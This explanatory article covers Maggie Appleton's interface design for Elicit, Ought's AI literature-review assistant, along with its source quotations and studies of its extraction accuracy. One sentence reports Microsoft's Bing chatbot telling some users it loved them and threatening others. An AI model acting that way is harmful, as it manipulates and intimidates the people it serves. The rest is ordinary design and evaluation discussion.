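# Maggie Appleton's interface design for Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant

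## What was Elicit, and what was Appleton hired to do?

Elicit is a research assistant that runs on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, summarise text and extract information from it. Most of Elicit's users are researchers who want to find and compare scientific papers. Ought, a small non-profit AI lab, built the first versions, and Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. Maggie Appleton, who lives in London, was the team's only designer and worked on the interface from 2022 to 2024.

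Elicit speeds up literature reviews, in which researchers find, read and compare the published studies that bear on a research question. Appleton gave an example in a September 2023 podcast interview, ShopTalk Show's *Language Models, AI, and Digital Gardens with Maggie Appleton*. A government that wants to give iron supplements to every child in the country first has to read the research on them, which can run to tens of thousands of papers. Usually, she said, the job falls to badly paid graduate students, who spend months reading PDFs and copying what they find into a very large spreadsheet. Copying the same facts, such as dose or sample size, from many papers into a table is called data extraction.

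Ought had practical reasons for starting with literature review. Around 30% of the researchers signing up for its earlier tools said they most needed help with it, according to Ought's *Elicit*, a plan the lab posted in spring 2022. Researchers also already had a step-by-step procedure for systematic reviews, the most careful kind of literature review, so Ought had a method to imitate and a benchmark for its results.

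### Reasoning in small pieces

Ought's stated mission, to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", went well beyond literature reviews. Open-ended reasoning meant thinking about questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. The staff also saw Elicit as a way to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The research idea behind the product was factored cognition: complex reasoning can be built from small pieces of thinking that each make sense alone. In an online question session in August 2022, Ought illustrated it with a question that researchers often ask about a medical trial, "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question splits up roughly like this:

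- Were the participants blind to their treatment?
  - Did the study use a placebo, a dummy treatment?
    - Which paragraphs of the paper deal with placebos?
      - Does this one paragraph mention a placebo?
  - Could participants tell whether they were in the placebo group?
- Were the researchers blind to it as well?

At the deepest level, a model answers a narrow question about a single paragraph. Ought suggested that a typical response might be a confidence level plus the phrases in the paragraph that matter most. This was a sketch of how such a system could work, and Ought did not present it as an interface already available to users. When a reader asked whether Elicit's users cared about the question, James Brady, the head of engineering, replied that they cared very much and that questions about the strength of evidence take up a large part of researchers' time.

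Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones that people can do and check separately. This makes process supervision possible, which is judging or training an AI system by its reasoning steps rather than by its final results alone (outcome supervision). For literature reviews, outcome supervision would mean collecting many finished reviews and training one model to produce text that looks like them. Ought chose instead to study how expert reviewers work, break their reasoning into steps and build models for the steps. It expected this to be more useful for questions with no measurable result, and safer as AI systems grew more powerful.

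Elicit's staff combined many small language-model calls with search and ordinary code. They called this method "composition", while other developers call it "prompt chaining".

### Elicit before Appleton

By the spring of 2022, Ought had spent about seven months on the literature review workflow, which combined about ten subtasks, including searching, summarising, sorting papers by type of study, extracting data and finding critiques. Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) describes in detail how the system processed a question as of April 25 that year.

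When a user typed in a question, Elicit dropped filler words such as "the" and "and" and sent the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar, a large database of academic papers. It retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results, two language models ranked them for relevance, and the best eight went into a table with one paper per row. The feature users noticed most was a short sentence on what each abstract implied about their question. Ought had trained a version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in June 2020, on roughly 2,000 examples to write these sentences. Users could add columns, such as the number of participants, the intervention or the dose, and other models filled them in. A paper's detail view showed later papers that were likely to criticise its methods.

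Ought was already making interface decisions with users' trust in Elicit in mind. The column of one-sentence summaries was first headed "Answer to your question". The team changed this to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old heading sounded too strong and left users unsure where the answer came from. They also told users to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate and to check it by clicking on each row and reading the abstract or the paper. One known danger was hallucination, when a language model makes a statement that its source or the facts do not support. GPT-3 sometimes made things up even when given the whole abstract.

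Elicit still had a small audience when Ought posted its plan. Over 1,500 people used it each month, about 150 of them on more than five days a month. Use then seems to have grown steeply, as Appleton writes in her 2024 retrospective, *Leaving Elicit*, that it had 10,000 monthly users when she joined. The two figures are only a few months apart, but both could be right, since Ought was already warning in April that more users than expected might break the app.

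### The first designer

Appleton started as a user of Elicit. She got access to the alpha, an early test version, in July 2021 and was "immediately hooked", she wrote in *Joining Ought* (Appleton, 2022). The papers it found were about as good as those from Google Scholar, but the GPT-3 summary next to each one won her over because it showed her why Elicit had returned that paper. She called this "a small difference, but a huge help" for anyone overwhelmed by PDFs. She also wrote that people still had to double-check the summaries, a warning that Ought gave its users too.

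Appleton's CV, on her *About* page, lists a degree in cultural anthropology, which she found hard to turn into a living, and then freelance design and illustration. From 2016 to 2021 she worked for egghead, a company that teaches programming, where she drew pictures and metaphors for abstract programming concepts and gradually moved into interface design. She was then head of design at HASH, which was developing an open standard for exchanging content between note-taking and document editors such as Notion.

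None of this involved machine learning. "I am also new to this space," she wrote when she announced the move, adding that she had not yet worked on any project of the kind. She had prepared by watching a video series on neural networks and reading Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and articles from the online journal *Distill*. Anthropologists who study technology had given her a critical view of AI, but she had never looked into how the systems worked. As she pointed out, GPT-3 was barely two years old and designers had few established patterns for products built on it, so hardly anyone in 2022 had much more experience designing them than she did.

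Ought hired Appleton as its "first product designer". She later said that she had expected to lay out sidebars, write clear error messages, pick accessible colours and make the buttons behave consistently. She did those things, but she spent far more of her time working out which problems were real, writing them down, testing possible solutions on users and justifying her decisions. For eight months the team had neither a product manager nor a front-end developer (the programmer who builds what users see), and she helped to cover both roles. In September 2023 she told ShopTalk Show that, as the interface designer, she had to make it "super easy" for users to check every single answer if they needed to. Source checking, which means comparing an AI-generated answer with the passage of the paper it is said to come from, became one of the main concerns of the interface design.

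Appleton's own accounts differ slightly on when she started. On her CV she dates the job from June 2022 to June 2024, but in her post about joining she gave the end of August 2022 as her starting date. In November 2022 she also wrote in *Now*, a log she has kept on her website since 2020, that she had been at Ought "since late August" (Appleton, 2026). The later date is better supported, because she wrote both posts at the time and her CV also lists her at HASH until July 2022. June may be when she accepted the offer, or she may have rounded. She decided to leave in April 2024 and worked her last day that June, so she was there for about 22 months.

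### From Ought to Elicit

Appleton's employer changed thirteen months into her job, when Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter (Ought, 2023). The non-profit sold the new company its intellectual property in exchange for equity, and expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Three independent directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell. Most of the staff moved to the new company. In her log, Appleton attributed the change to the team's difficulty raising enough charitable money to hire people and grow the product.

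Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding and said more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. At the same time, it launched a new version that could collect concepts across papers as well as search for papers, so a user could ask for all the known effects of creatine and get a list. Appleton left in 2024 and then built AI prototypes at Normally, a London design studio that closed in January 2025. Since October 2025 she has worked at GitHub Next, the research arm of the software platform GitHub.

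### Which parts of Elicit were hers?

Elicit already had an interface when Appleton joined, so the statement on her CV that she "designed the initial version of Elicit" cannot be literally true. Her post about joining includes screenshots from July 2022, before she started, of the search page, the results page, a page of suggested questions and the detail view of a single paper. In November 2022, three months into the job, she wrote in her log that users loved "the current version".

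She more plausibly meant the first version of the rebuilt product, released with the new company in September 2023. Her other remarks fit this. She has called the Elicit she joined "mostly a promising prototype", and she says the team rebuilt the front and back end while she was there. In her log entry for November 2022, she describes the team "designing and prototyping some wildly different interfaces". In September 2023 she was moving users to a beta that embarrassed her. It had "a thousand big and small UX cuts" (flaws in the user experience), which she got up every morning to fix. By her count, she designed a hundred prototypes over the two years.

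Appleton probably worked on most of the screens in the 2023 version. She was the only designer, and for part of the time there was no front-end developer to share the decisions with. She also worked eight time zones away from most of her colleagues and later complained that she had nobody to discuss ideas with when she was stuck. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that she did a good deal of the work independently.

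Individual features are much harder to attribute to Appleton, and several that might look like hers predate her work. The table with one paper per row and columns for extracted facts was in place by April 2022. In early 2022 Ought also shipped other interface changes, including a cleaner table view, sorting, keyword filters and a way to explore papers one column at a time. Appleton inherited the table and kept it, and in 2023 she described it to ShopTalk Show as an "old-school classic".

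It is also unclear how much of Elicit's source checking was Appleton's work. She said in that interview that "we point them to the exact quote in the paper", but the basic function probably came before her. Byun and Stuhlmüller, both then at Ought, wrote in an essay about the Elicit of early 2022 that researchers could expand an answer and see which parts of the paper it came from. The dating is slightly uncertain because the essay's references carry access dates from November 2022, when Appleton had already started, and the two may have revised the text by then. If the function did come before her, her contribution would be its later form and ease of use. She also mentioned a plan to let users go through papers one by one and mark each as reviewed, but again she said "we" were thinking of building it.

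Appleton did not claim credit for the idea of the product. When one of the hosts said it must be good to work on something so clearly useful, she answered that she could "take no credit for that" and praised the founders.

The company's own publications do not show which features Appleton designed either. Elicit's September 2023 announcement names investors but no designer. In its year-end newsletter, Elicit (2024) credited only "we" with tags for organising papers, yes/no/maybe columns for screening them, and Notebooks, which put searching, chatting and data extraction into one workflow. Appleton had left halfway through 2024, so some of these features may have had a different designer, or none.

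## Why did Appleton favour small, visible steps over a chat box?

Appleton's arguments are easier to trace than her interface designs because she made them publicly under her own name. She explained them most fully in *Squish Meets Structure* (Appleton, 2023), a talk she first gave online at a Smashing Conference event in mid-2023 and later repeated in Freiburg and Antwerp.

Appleton used the word "squish" to describe how language models behave. Nobody fully understands what happens inside them, and the same question can produce different answers. People expect a computer to do the same thing every time they press the same button, and when it doesn't, a programmer can usually find the fault in the code. One of her slides showed someone asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. No such record exists, but over a few minutes ChatGPT named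 three different record holders with three different times.

Appleton argued that products put language models behind the same boxes and buttons as ordinary software, so users expect predictable results, which the models can't guarantee. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, told some users it loved them and threatened others, which surprised the people who had built it. Appleton thought unpredictable systems might eventually need new kinds of interface, but for the time being she wanted designers to restrain them.

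How much restraint language models needed depended on the task. Appleton drew a line with squish at one end and structure at the other, and listed several ways for developers to move along it. These included lowering the "temperature" (how random the model's output is), training the model further on human ratings of its answers, and writing a tighter prompt (the instructions given to the model) with examples of the output they want. Neither extreme was very useful. At a temperature of 2, the model's answer to a request for books on architectural history soon broke down into nonsense, while at the structured end, older programs already did jobs such as keyword search more efficiently.

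Appleton put experimental poetry towards the squishy end and extracting facts from scientific papers towards the structured end. She didn't spend long on the reason in the talk, but a surprising line may improve a poem, whereas a surprising dose in a table of trials is probably a mistake. She told ShopTalk Show that Ought had chosen literature review partly because it demands very high accuracy. She said Elicit was by then above 90% accurate on most answers, but still not 100%, in a field where people need to be very sure.

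### The magnesium question

Appleton's worked example was the question "What are the side effects of magnesium supplements?" She first asked GPT-4, at the time the most capable model on the market, and got a plausible list that she was "quite tempted to just accept". But she couldn't tell whether the list came from medical research or a random blog. If one of the side effects was wrong, she had no way to trace where the mistake came from.

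She then asked how a careful human researcher would answer the question, and split the work into steps that copied the method. People could inspect what went into each step and what came out. In practice that would mean something like this:

| Step | What the system does | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for papers on Google Scholar | Which papers it found, and whether a well-known one is missing |
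| Ranking | A model reads the titles and abstracts and orders them by closeness to the question | Whether the top papers are really about magnesium supplements |
| Filtering | Ordinary software filters the papers, for example by citations | The cut-off, and which papers it removed |
| Sub-questions | A model asks how age and gender affect the side effects, at what dose they appear and how common each one is | Each answer, against the paper it came from |
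| Summary | A model condenses the findings | Whether the summary matches the answers above it |

The ranking step uses a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. In Appleton's illustration, "Freiburg has excellent pretzels" scored 0.711 against "Freiburg makes baked goods", where 1 would be a perfect match, and only 0.026 against "design is hard". A high score means that a paper is on the right topic, but the score doesn't measure the quality of the study, which is one reason to keep filters and human judgement in the process.

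Appleton admitted that the final summary "might not be that different" from GPT-4's. The extra work mainly lets researchers check the answer. A researcher who doubts one of the side effects can go back and see whether the search brought in a bad paper or the model misread a good one. Appleton also said that "we can see its reasoning along the way", which is a slight overstatement, because people see the intermediate results but not what happens inside each model call. Each call does so little, though, that they can often judge its output without knowing how the model produced it.

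### Tiny reasoning engines

Appleton called each of these model calls a "tiny reasoning engine" and wanted designers to build it for a single narrow task. She listed summarising, extracting structured data from long texts, finding contradictions between claims, comparing claims, and generating research questions. The engines should run over material that people already trust, such as scientific papers, their own notes or Wikipedia. The model then reads and compares the documents, and the facts come from them rather than from its training.

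Appleton described how Elicit split a task into small steps in an April 2024 podcast interview, devtools.fm's *Visual Storytelling in Tech, Designing for AI, and the Future of Coding*. To find the dose used in a study, the system ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance to dosage, took the top three and checked whether they gave a dose. A different language model then checked the answer.

Chaining prompts together already had some experimental support. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) asked 20 people to do tasks with a chain of prompts and with a standard interface, both running on the same model. In one example, the chain made a blunt review of a presentation more helpful by listing the problems, suggesting fixes for each and then writing a friendly paragraph. Participants got better results with chains about 82% of the time, and found the system more transparent and easier to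 control. The study was small and used a model from the GPT-3 era, so the gain in quality may well have shrunk since. The gain in transparency has probably lasted better, because it comes from showing people the intermediate results.

### The empty box

Appleton applied the same thinking to what users see. She complained that many new products opened with a "Magic AI" box that could supposedly do anything. Such a box has no affordances, the designer's term for features that show people how to use a thing, like the handle on a door. Users have to work out what the product does, what to ask it and how to word the request. The claim is also false, since the box can't do things like deliver coffee. She preferred "spell-check sized" tools that do one specific thing well.

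Appleton's friend Amelia Wattenberger pointed out in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that a chat box looks just like a login form or a credit card field. She also disliked that each reply stands alone. A writer who asks a chatbot for two rounds of edits has to scroll back and forth, line by line, to see what changed. This would be an even bigger nuisance in a literature review, where much of the work is comparing papers.

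Elicit's table dealt with most of these complaints. Its column headings showed what kinds of facts the system could extract, and each column applied the same question to every paper, so researchers could compare the answers by reading down it. Appleton told ShopTalk Show that users could sort and filter papers by citation count and journal quality, with "no crazy chatbot kind of paradigms here". Unpredictable output appeared only in the cells, and the controls around them worked as they do in any spreadsheet.

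Elicit defended the table at more length in a post from around May 2024, *Living Documents as a UX Pattern in AI*. Appleton probably didn't write it, though the argument sounds a lot like hers and she was still at the company when Conffab linked to it on 24 May, in *Living documents as an AI UX pattern* (2024). The post has no byline, and Maxime's *LLMs are a new medium* and Pattern Playground's *Living document* both credit it to Adam Wiggins. It is better evidence of what Elicit's designers thought as a group than of her own views.

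The post, which Wiggins may have written, illustrated the scale. A table of fifty papers and twenty columns has 1,000 cells, and each cell may need a handful of model calls, far too many for anyone to follow as a conversation. But making every step visible didn't mean that anyone would look at it. According to the post, someone who uploaded 3,000 PDFs would typically scan the first 10 to 20 rows, adjust the query until those looked right, and then download everything without viewing most of the results in Elicit. Some may have checked the rest in Excel.

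### Transparent to whom?

Appleton wanted users to be able to inspect the steps without having to see the prompts. "We should hide the prompts from the users," she told ShopTalk Show. She compared prompts to code, which the makers of an app should write, test and perfect. A team might spend a week on a prompt, and a user with five minutes was unlikely to write a better one. She acknowledged some debate about this, and that people might one day get used to editing prompts themselves.

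She took a similar view on devtools.fm when a host noticed that Elicit's homepage didn't mention AI. She replied that what the back end contained shouldn't be too relevant to users. But earlier in the interview, she had said that users have to understand language models because of the way the tool uses them.

Her position makes more sense if researchers and developers need different kinds of transparency. A researcher checking a dose needs the sentence in the paper that states it, and seeing the prompt wouldn't help much. The prompt is more useful to a developer trying to find out why the system keeps getting doses wrong. So for data extraction, researchers lose little when the prompt is hidden.

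The case for hiding prompts is weaker when the system chooses or summarises papers. If a hidden prompt defines what counts as relevant, researchers can see which papers ranked highest but not the rule that ranked them, and quotations from the papers won't show whether the rule was good. This is a serious gap in a systematic review, where researchers have to explain how they chose their studies. The experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't support hidden prompts either, because participants could edit the prompt at each step, and some of the extra control they felt may have come from that.

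Elicit's users still wrote prompts of a sort. The *Living Documents* post described column names as "a type of query" and suggested that users might rephrase a question when the system flagged its answers as low-confidence. Elicit had reduced prompting to a few words at the top of a column, which is much easier than starting with an empty box.

### The case for chat

In *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots*, Appleton called chat "flexible, familiar, and easy to implement" and a great solution in many cases, but also "the lazy solution". One of her own sketches was a writing app in which background characters, including a devil's advocate, comment on a draft. Another was a writing app that offers help through a right-click menu. Users wouldn't have to write prompts, but they would mostly get the kinds of help the designer had thought of in advance, while a chat box lets them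 ask for something else.

A more basic objection is that the complaint about affordances treats AI products as tools. In *The Chat Bar Isn't Lazy Design*, metedata argues that an agent, a model that carries out a whole job by itself, is closer to a coworker, and people talk to their coworkers. This is a fair point about handing over work, but it's less helpful for checking it, since anyone who asked a coworker for a literature review would still want to see the spreadsheet.

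Experiments comparing the two kinds of interface have not shown either to be clearly better. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), Figliè, Caputo and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts for three increasingly difficult tasks. The chatbot felt less demanding overall and was faster on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. A research review in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) similarly reports that chat takes less effort to learn but can lose its appeal as people get used to a graphical interface. Literature reviewers do long, complicated tasks and often repeat them, so these findings give some support to Appleton's approach, although the main experiment used factory data rather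 than papers.

Structure can also put people off. In a graduate robotics course described in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), some students used ChatGPT through a structured interface. Of these students, 46% sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. They wrote clearer prompts while they had the interface, but the improvement disappeared once they went back to the normal version.

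Newer models have also weakened the assumption that a designer must build the structure by hand. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models respond to requests by generating an interface suited to the task, and found up to a 72% improvement in human preference over chat. The system in *Generative UI* (2026) builds a custom interactive page for any prompt in about a minute. The paper acknowledges that the system is not as good as human experts, but people overwhelmingly preferred its pages to ordinary chat output. Users of such systems still start with the empty box that Appleton disliked, but they get something like the specific tools she wanted.

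### Elicit adds chat, then agents

Elicit began adding chat while Appleton still worked there. Its update log, Elicit (2026), lists a guide to chatting with papers on 5 April 2024 and improvements to the feature on 6 May. It isn't clear whether she designed the feature, argued against it or had little to do with it.

The bigger change came after Appleton left, when Elicit launched a Research Agent for paying users in December 2025 (Elicit, 2025). The agent asks clarifying questions, breaks the request into a "systematic program" and then runs it. Users can watch it work and revise the result through chat. Elicit still split large tasks into small ones, but the model now chose the steps, which Appleton had given designers the job of choosing. The company presented this as an escape from "a rigid, linear process".

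In March 2026 Elicit made the agent the main way into the product and moved the older tools to a sidebar or a menu. It told users that instead of choosing a tool first, "you can now just ask a question." This is very close to the chat box Appleton had argued against. According to Elicit's log, on 30 September it turned paper search and data extraction, previously separate tools, into skills that run inside the agent.

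Elicit kept more of her approach to checking. It advertises that users can follow the agent's reasoning and methods in real time and check every claim through sentence-level citations. But a plan that changes with each question gives users more to check than a fixed procedure does, because they also have to judge whether the agent chose sensible steps. On its help page, Elicit still recommends its fixed workflows for systematic reviews, and the agent for exploring a topic or going beyond academic papers. Appleton made much the same division in 2023, with more structure for more rigorous work.

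Her own work has moved towards chat too. In April 2024 she told devtools.fm that people who can't program might soon get the apps they need by describing them to a chatbot. *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment* (Appleton, 2026) presents Ace, a GitHub Next research prototype that software teams use to work with coding agents. Ace's main workspace is a group chat, and she told the audience that the team was reinventing no more than it needed to.

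She didn't mention her old objection to chatbots in that talk. Besides the chat, Ace has a running summary of the work, a live preview of the app and a view of every change to the code. For bigger features, the agent first writes a plan, which the whole team can edit before building starts. This lets people catch a bad decision early, as the steps in her magnesium example did.

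## How could a researcher check Elicit's answers?

Appleton told ShopTalk Show in September 2023 that users should be able to double-check every answer. By then, Elicit linked each answer to a supporting quotation. A way to mark papers as reviewed was still an idea, so anyone working through a long table presumably had to track their own progress.

The citation counts in the table helped users judge a paper, but not whether Elicit had extracted its details correctly. The table could still list the wrong dose for a famous trial. Users depended on the quotation to catch such errors.

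Krycho described using Elicit in *Initial Notes on Elicit*, written while Ought still ran the product. Everything Elicit displayed linked back to the text it came from, and clicking a result opened the paper itself if Elicit could share it. Krycho thought these defaults encouraged people to read the papers.

### Where the quotation came from

One of ShopTalk's hosts remarked that language models could link to their sources but generally don't. Appleton replied that a model can't do this alone, but a larger system built around it can. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described the system Ought was using around the end of 2022, which answered a question about a paper in three steps:

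1. A small ranking model called monoT5 put the paper's paragraphs in order of relevance to the question.
2. Ordinary software pasted the top paragraph into a prompt, together with the paper's title and the question.
3. A descendant of GPT-3 answered in a phrase or sentence. The prompt told it to use only what the paragraph supported, and not to report findings from other papers that the paragraph cited.

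Elicit could show where an answer came from because its software picked the source paragraph before the model generated the answer. This also prevented made-up sources, since the model didn't have to provide one.

Ought also tried pasting as much of the paper as would fit into a single prompt, whereas Elicit worked from a paragraph it could show the researcher. On questions about placebos, the two methods were about equally accurate. Pasting the paper scored 69% at telling whether a trial used a placebo and 30% at describing the placebo, while Elicit scored 71% and 25%. But when the paper was pasted in, nobody could tell which part of it the answer came from, which Ought considered a big weakness.

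The prompt also told the model that if it didn't know the answer, it should reply that the excerpt didn't mention it. This gave the model an alternative to guessing. But the model was given only one paragraph, so "not mentioned" meant only that the answer wasn't in that paragraph, and users could easily think it wasn't anywhere in the paper.

### What did the accuracy figures measure?

In 2022 Ought estimated a misrepresentation rate of about 10% and called it unacceptable. The figure seems to refer to the one-sentence summaries that Elicit wrote from abstracts, but Ought gave no sample size. UBC Wiki's *Elicit.com*, which collects librarians' advice on the tool, still warns of an inaccuracy rate of around 10%, even though the product has changed a great deal.

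Appleton's 2023 figure of above 90% on most answers is hard to interpret too, because she didn't give a sample or say what counted as accurate. "Most answers" also leaves room for questions on which Elicit did much worse, and Reppert and colleagues had found several of those eight months earlier:

| What Elicit had to work out | Cases tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% |
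| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% |
| Which experiments a paper reported | 50 | 40% |
| Which groups of participants each trial compared | 50 | 55% |
| How well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% |

Most of these questions are harder than finding a sample size, although Ought chose the placebo task partly because it was fairly easy. Elicit may have improved a lot by September, but Appleton's remark is too vague to show by how much.

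### What a quotation can catch

Invented facts are the easiest mistakes to catch, because the quoted passage won't support them. In one of Ought's tests, Elicit answered that the participants in a study had followed their treatment, although one man had dropped out because of compliance problems.

The check works only if people read the whole sentence. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found four fabrications in 90 Elicit extractions. Three included values that appeared nowhere in the source paper. The fourth was a real value with the wrong label, so a reviewer who searched the PDF for the number would have found it.

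Researchers need more thought to catch passages that Elicit has misread. Elicit told Krycho that a literature review had five participants. Krycho found this odd and followed the link. The number came from a study that the review cited. If the paper had been a small trial, the same quotation might have looked fine. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues report that Elicit often took a mention of ethics approval as evidence that a study had registered its protocol. Reviewers who know the difference between the two would spot this error from the quotation.

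Quotations help least when the system never found the relevant passage. One of Ought's test papers reported a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and severe respiratory failure. The ranking model chose a paragraph that compared outcomes in the vitamin C and placebo groups, but missed the sentence explaining that the placebo was 5% dextrose in water. A careful user could tell from the quotation that the trial had used a placebo, but not what was in it. In 10 of the 14 trials that Elicit wrongly classed as having no placebo, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo.

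Missed information was a common failure, accounting for 51 of the 64 errors in the test of how well participants kept to their treatment. Krycho's notes suggest how this could mislead people. For one paper, Elicit listed five things it had found no mention of, including the funding source, the number of participants and preregistration, and Krycho trusted the paper less as a result. That was reasonable if the paper did leave them out, but Elicit could have produced the same list by looking at the wrong paragraphs.

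Users could have caught most of Elicit's placebo mistakes by searching the PDF for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". A simple program that Ought wrote to look for such words classified 94% of the trials correctly, compared with 71% for Elicit. Searching works less well for treatment adherence, which researchers describe in many different ways.

### Checking a table of 200 papers

Suppose a researcher has a table of 200 papers with one column, for dose, and ten of the answers (5%) are wrong. The table doesn't show which ten. At a minute per quotation, checking the whole column takes three hours and twenty minutes. This is much faster than reading 200 papers, but it exposes only the mistakes that are visible in the quotations. If Elicit overlooked the dose in six of those ten papers, the researcher will have to open every paper marked "not mentioned" and look for the dose.

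Spot checks are quicker but miss most of the errors. A random sample of 20 answers contains one error on average, but about a third of such samples contain none, in which case the researcher may well decide that the column has no errors. Scanning only the first 10 to 20 rows, as Elicit's designers said users did, is no better, since that sample is no bigger and isn't random.

With more columns, more papers contain errors. A ten-column table has 2,000 answers and 100 errors, and if the errors fall at random, about 80 of the 200 papers contain at least one. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 review whose team used Elicit to draft its data extraction, shows a similar pattern. Elicit and the human reviewers disagreed on only about 0.9% of the fields, but the disagreements affected 3 of the 15 studies.

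In another 2026 review, *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, one of three human reviewers checked each of Elicit's extractions. But people who publish systematic reviews have to describe their methods, so they are probably more careful than the average user.

### How accurate has Elicit been in later tests?

Elicit reports an error rate close to 5%. Its March 2025 post, *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review*, describes the company's own test. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues presented a newer test in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* in November 2026, but it wasn't independent either, because they work for Pfizer and Elicit. Outside researchers ran the other three tests in the table below, including the one in Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues' *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (2025).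 Lagisz and colleagues used free accounts from Elicit, but the company did not help design their study.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 90 extractions from 30 articles | 92% precision and 92% recall |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 7 variables in each of 20 trials | 50% matched the human version or added to it, 45.7% left out something important, 4.3% were different or wrong |
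| Lagisz and colleagues | 536 answers from 56 articles | 86.6% correct, then 82.1% after an upgrade |
| Elicit | 128 answers | 94% correct |
| Tang and colleagues | 319 tasks from 28 reviews | 95.6% correct |

Part of the spread comes from what each team counted as correct. Helms Andersen and colleagues accepted an answer with one data point missing, and only 80 of their 90 extractions were complete. Bianchi and colleagues were stricter about omissions, which affected 19 of the 20 answers about a treatment's effects. The human answers they used for comparison came from summaries on a nursing website, so some of the gaps may reflect different ideas of how much detail to include. Still, a quotation is little help in finding an omission, because it can support everything in an answer that leaves out half the results.

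The test by Lagisz and colleagues may have favored Elicit. They spent up to five rounds improving each prompt and dropped 20 of their 90 variables because Elicit still couldn't extract them accurately enough. A newcomer with untested prompts would probably get worse results. On a subset of the questions, two humans disagreed 1.9% of the time, while Elicit disagreed with the agreed human answer 10.6% of the time.

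In Elicit's own test, a language model graded the answers. By the company's account, such grading agrees with manual checking 89% of the time. The 11% disagreement rate is larger than the 6% error rate the test was measuring, so the true accuracy could be noticeably higher or lower than 94%. The test also used Elicit's built-in questions, such as participant count, which are likely to be easier than the ones researchers write for a particular review. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that Elicit got every study design right but only 77% of the answers specific to each review.

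The researchers also gave the same articles to ChatGPT and found no significant difference in accuracy. They had chosen Elicit because it let them upload all the papers at once and apply one prompt to every paper. This supports Appleton's case for the table, but more as a convenience for reviewers than as a way to get better answers.

When Lagisz and colleagues ran the same extractions from two accounts, the answers agreed about 90% of the time, but the quotations matched in only 200 of 536 cases. They differed in 248, and in the other 88 at least one account gave no quotation. (The abstract gives 46% as the share that matched, but this seems to be the share that differed.) Two different quotations may both be good, since papers often state a fact more than once, but the differences make it harder for one reviewer to repeat another's checks.

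In May 2025 Elicit moved all users to its "high accuracy" mode, and Lagisz and colleagues repeated the test. Only two answers now lacked a quotation, down from 72, which made Elicit much easier to check. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

### Papers that never reach the table

A researcher can't use the quotations to spot papers that Elicit failed to find. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, a 2025 preprint, tested Elicit's search on four published reviews. Elicit found 37.9% of the studies included in the reviews, while the original searches had found 93.5%. However, 39.6% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the original searches' results. The published version, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, noted that Elicit had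 found some studies the original teams missed, but concluded that it wasn't ready to replace traditional searching.

Tang and colleagues reported a much better result in 2026, with Elicit finding an average of 95.0% of the included studies across 888 reviews. The search has probably improved, but a search can also find more of the relevant papers by returning more papers overall. Tang and colleagues did not report how many irrelevant papers Elicit returned.

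Elicit may not have the full text of a paper it finds. In *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 review, Elicit lacked the full text of 10 of the 20 papers it had shortlisted in one search. A human reviewer judged those 10 from their titles and abstracts and retrieved the 6 that looked relevant.

### Checking in Elicit today

Elicit now offers more ways to check its work than Appleton described in 2023. In its 2026 post *Now Built for PRISMA 2020*, named after a reporting standard for systematic reviews, Elicit says users can click once from any extraction to the quotations, tables or figures behind it. It also gives supporting quotations for decisions to include or exclude a paper. Otherwise, a wrongly excluded paper would disappear without explanation, and in the company's March 2025 test Elicit screened out about one relevant paper in 16.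 The post doesn't credit these features to Appleton, who had left two years earlier.

The same post cites a randomised trial in which Elicit's hallucination rate was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. That is a good result, but the rate only covers invented facts, not information Elicit missed.

Having a person check the AI's answers may be as reliable as having people do all the work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), teams working on six reviews had Anthropic's model Claude extract the data and a person verify it. They got 9.0% of the data wrong, compared with 11.0% without AI, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed data was the most common error with both methods.

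Helms Andersen and colleagues and Lagisz and colleagues both recommend a more cautious method, using Elicit as the second of two data extractors. One person extracts the data independently, and another settles any disagreements between that person and Elicit. This can catch a passage Elicit missed, because the first person doesn't rely on the quotations Elicit chose. It can also catch human mistakes, and Lagisz and colleagues corrected eight in their own reference data this way. Elicit's help page likewise advises users to check who is right when a person and Elicit disagree. The drawback is that someone still has to read every paper.

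## Did the design serve Ought's aim of supervising how AI reasons?

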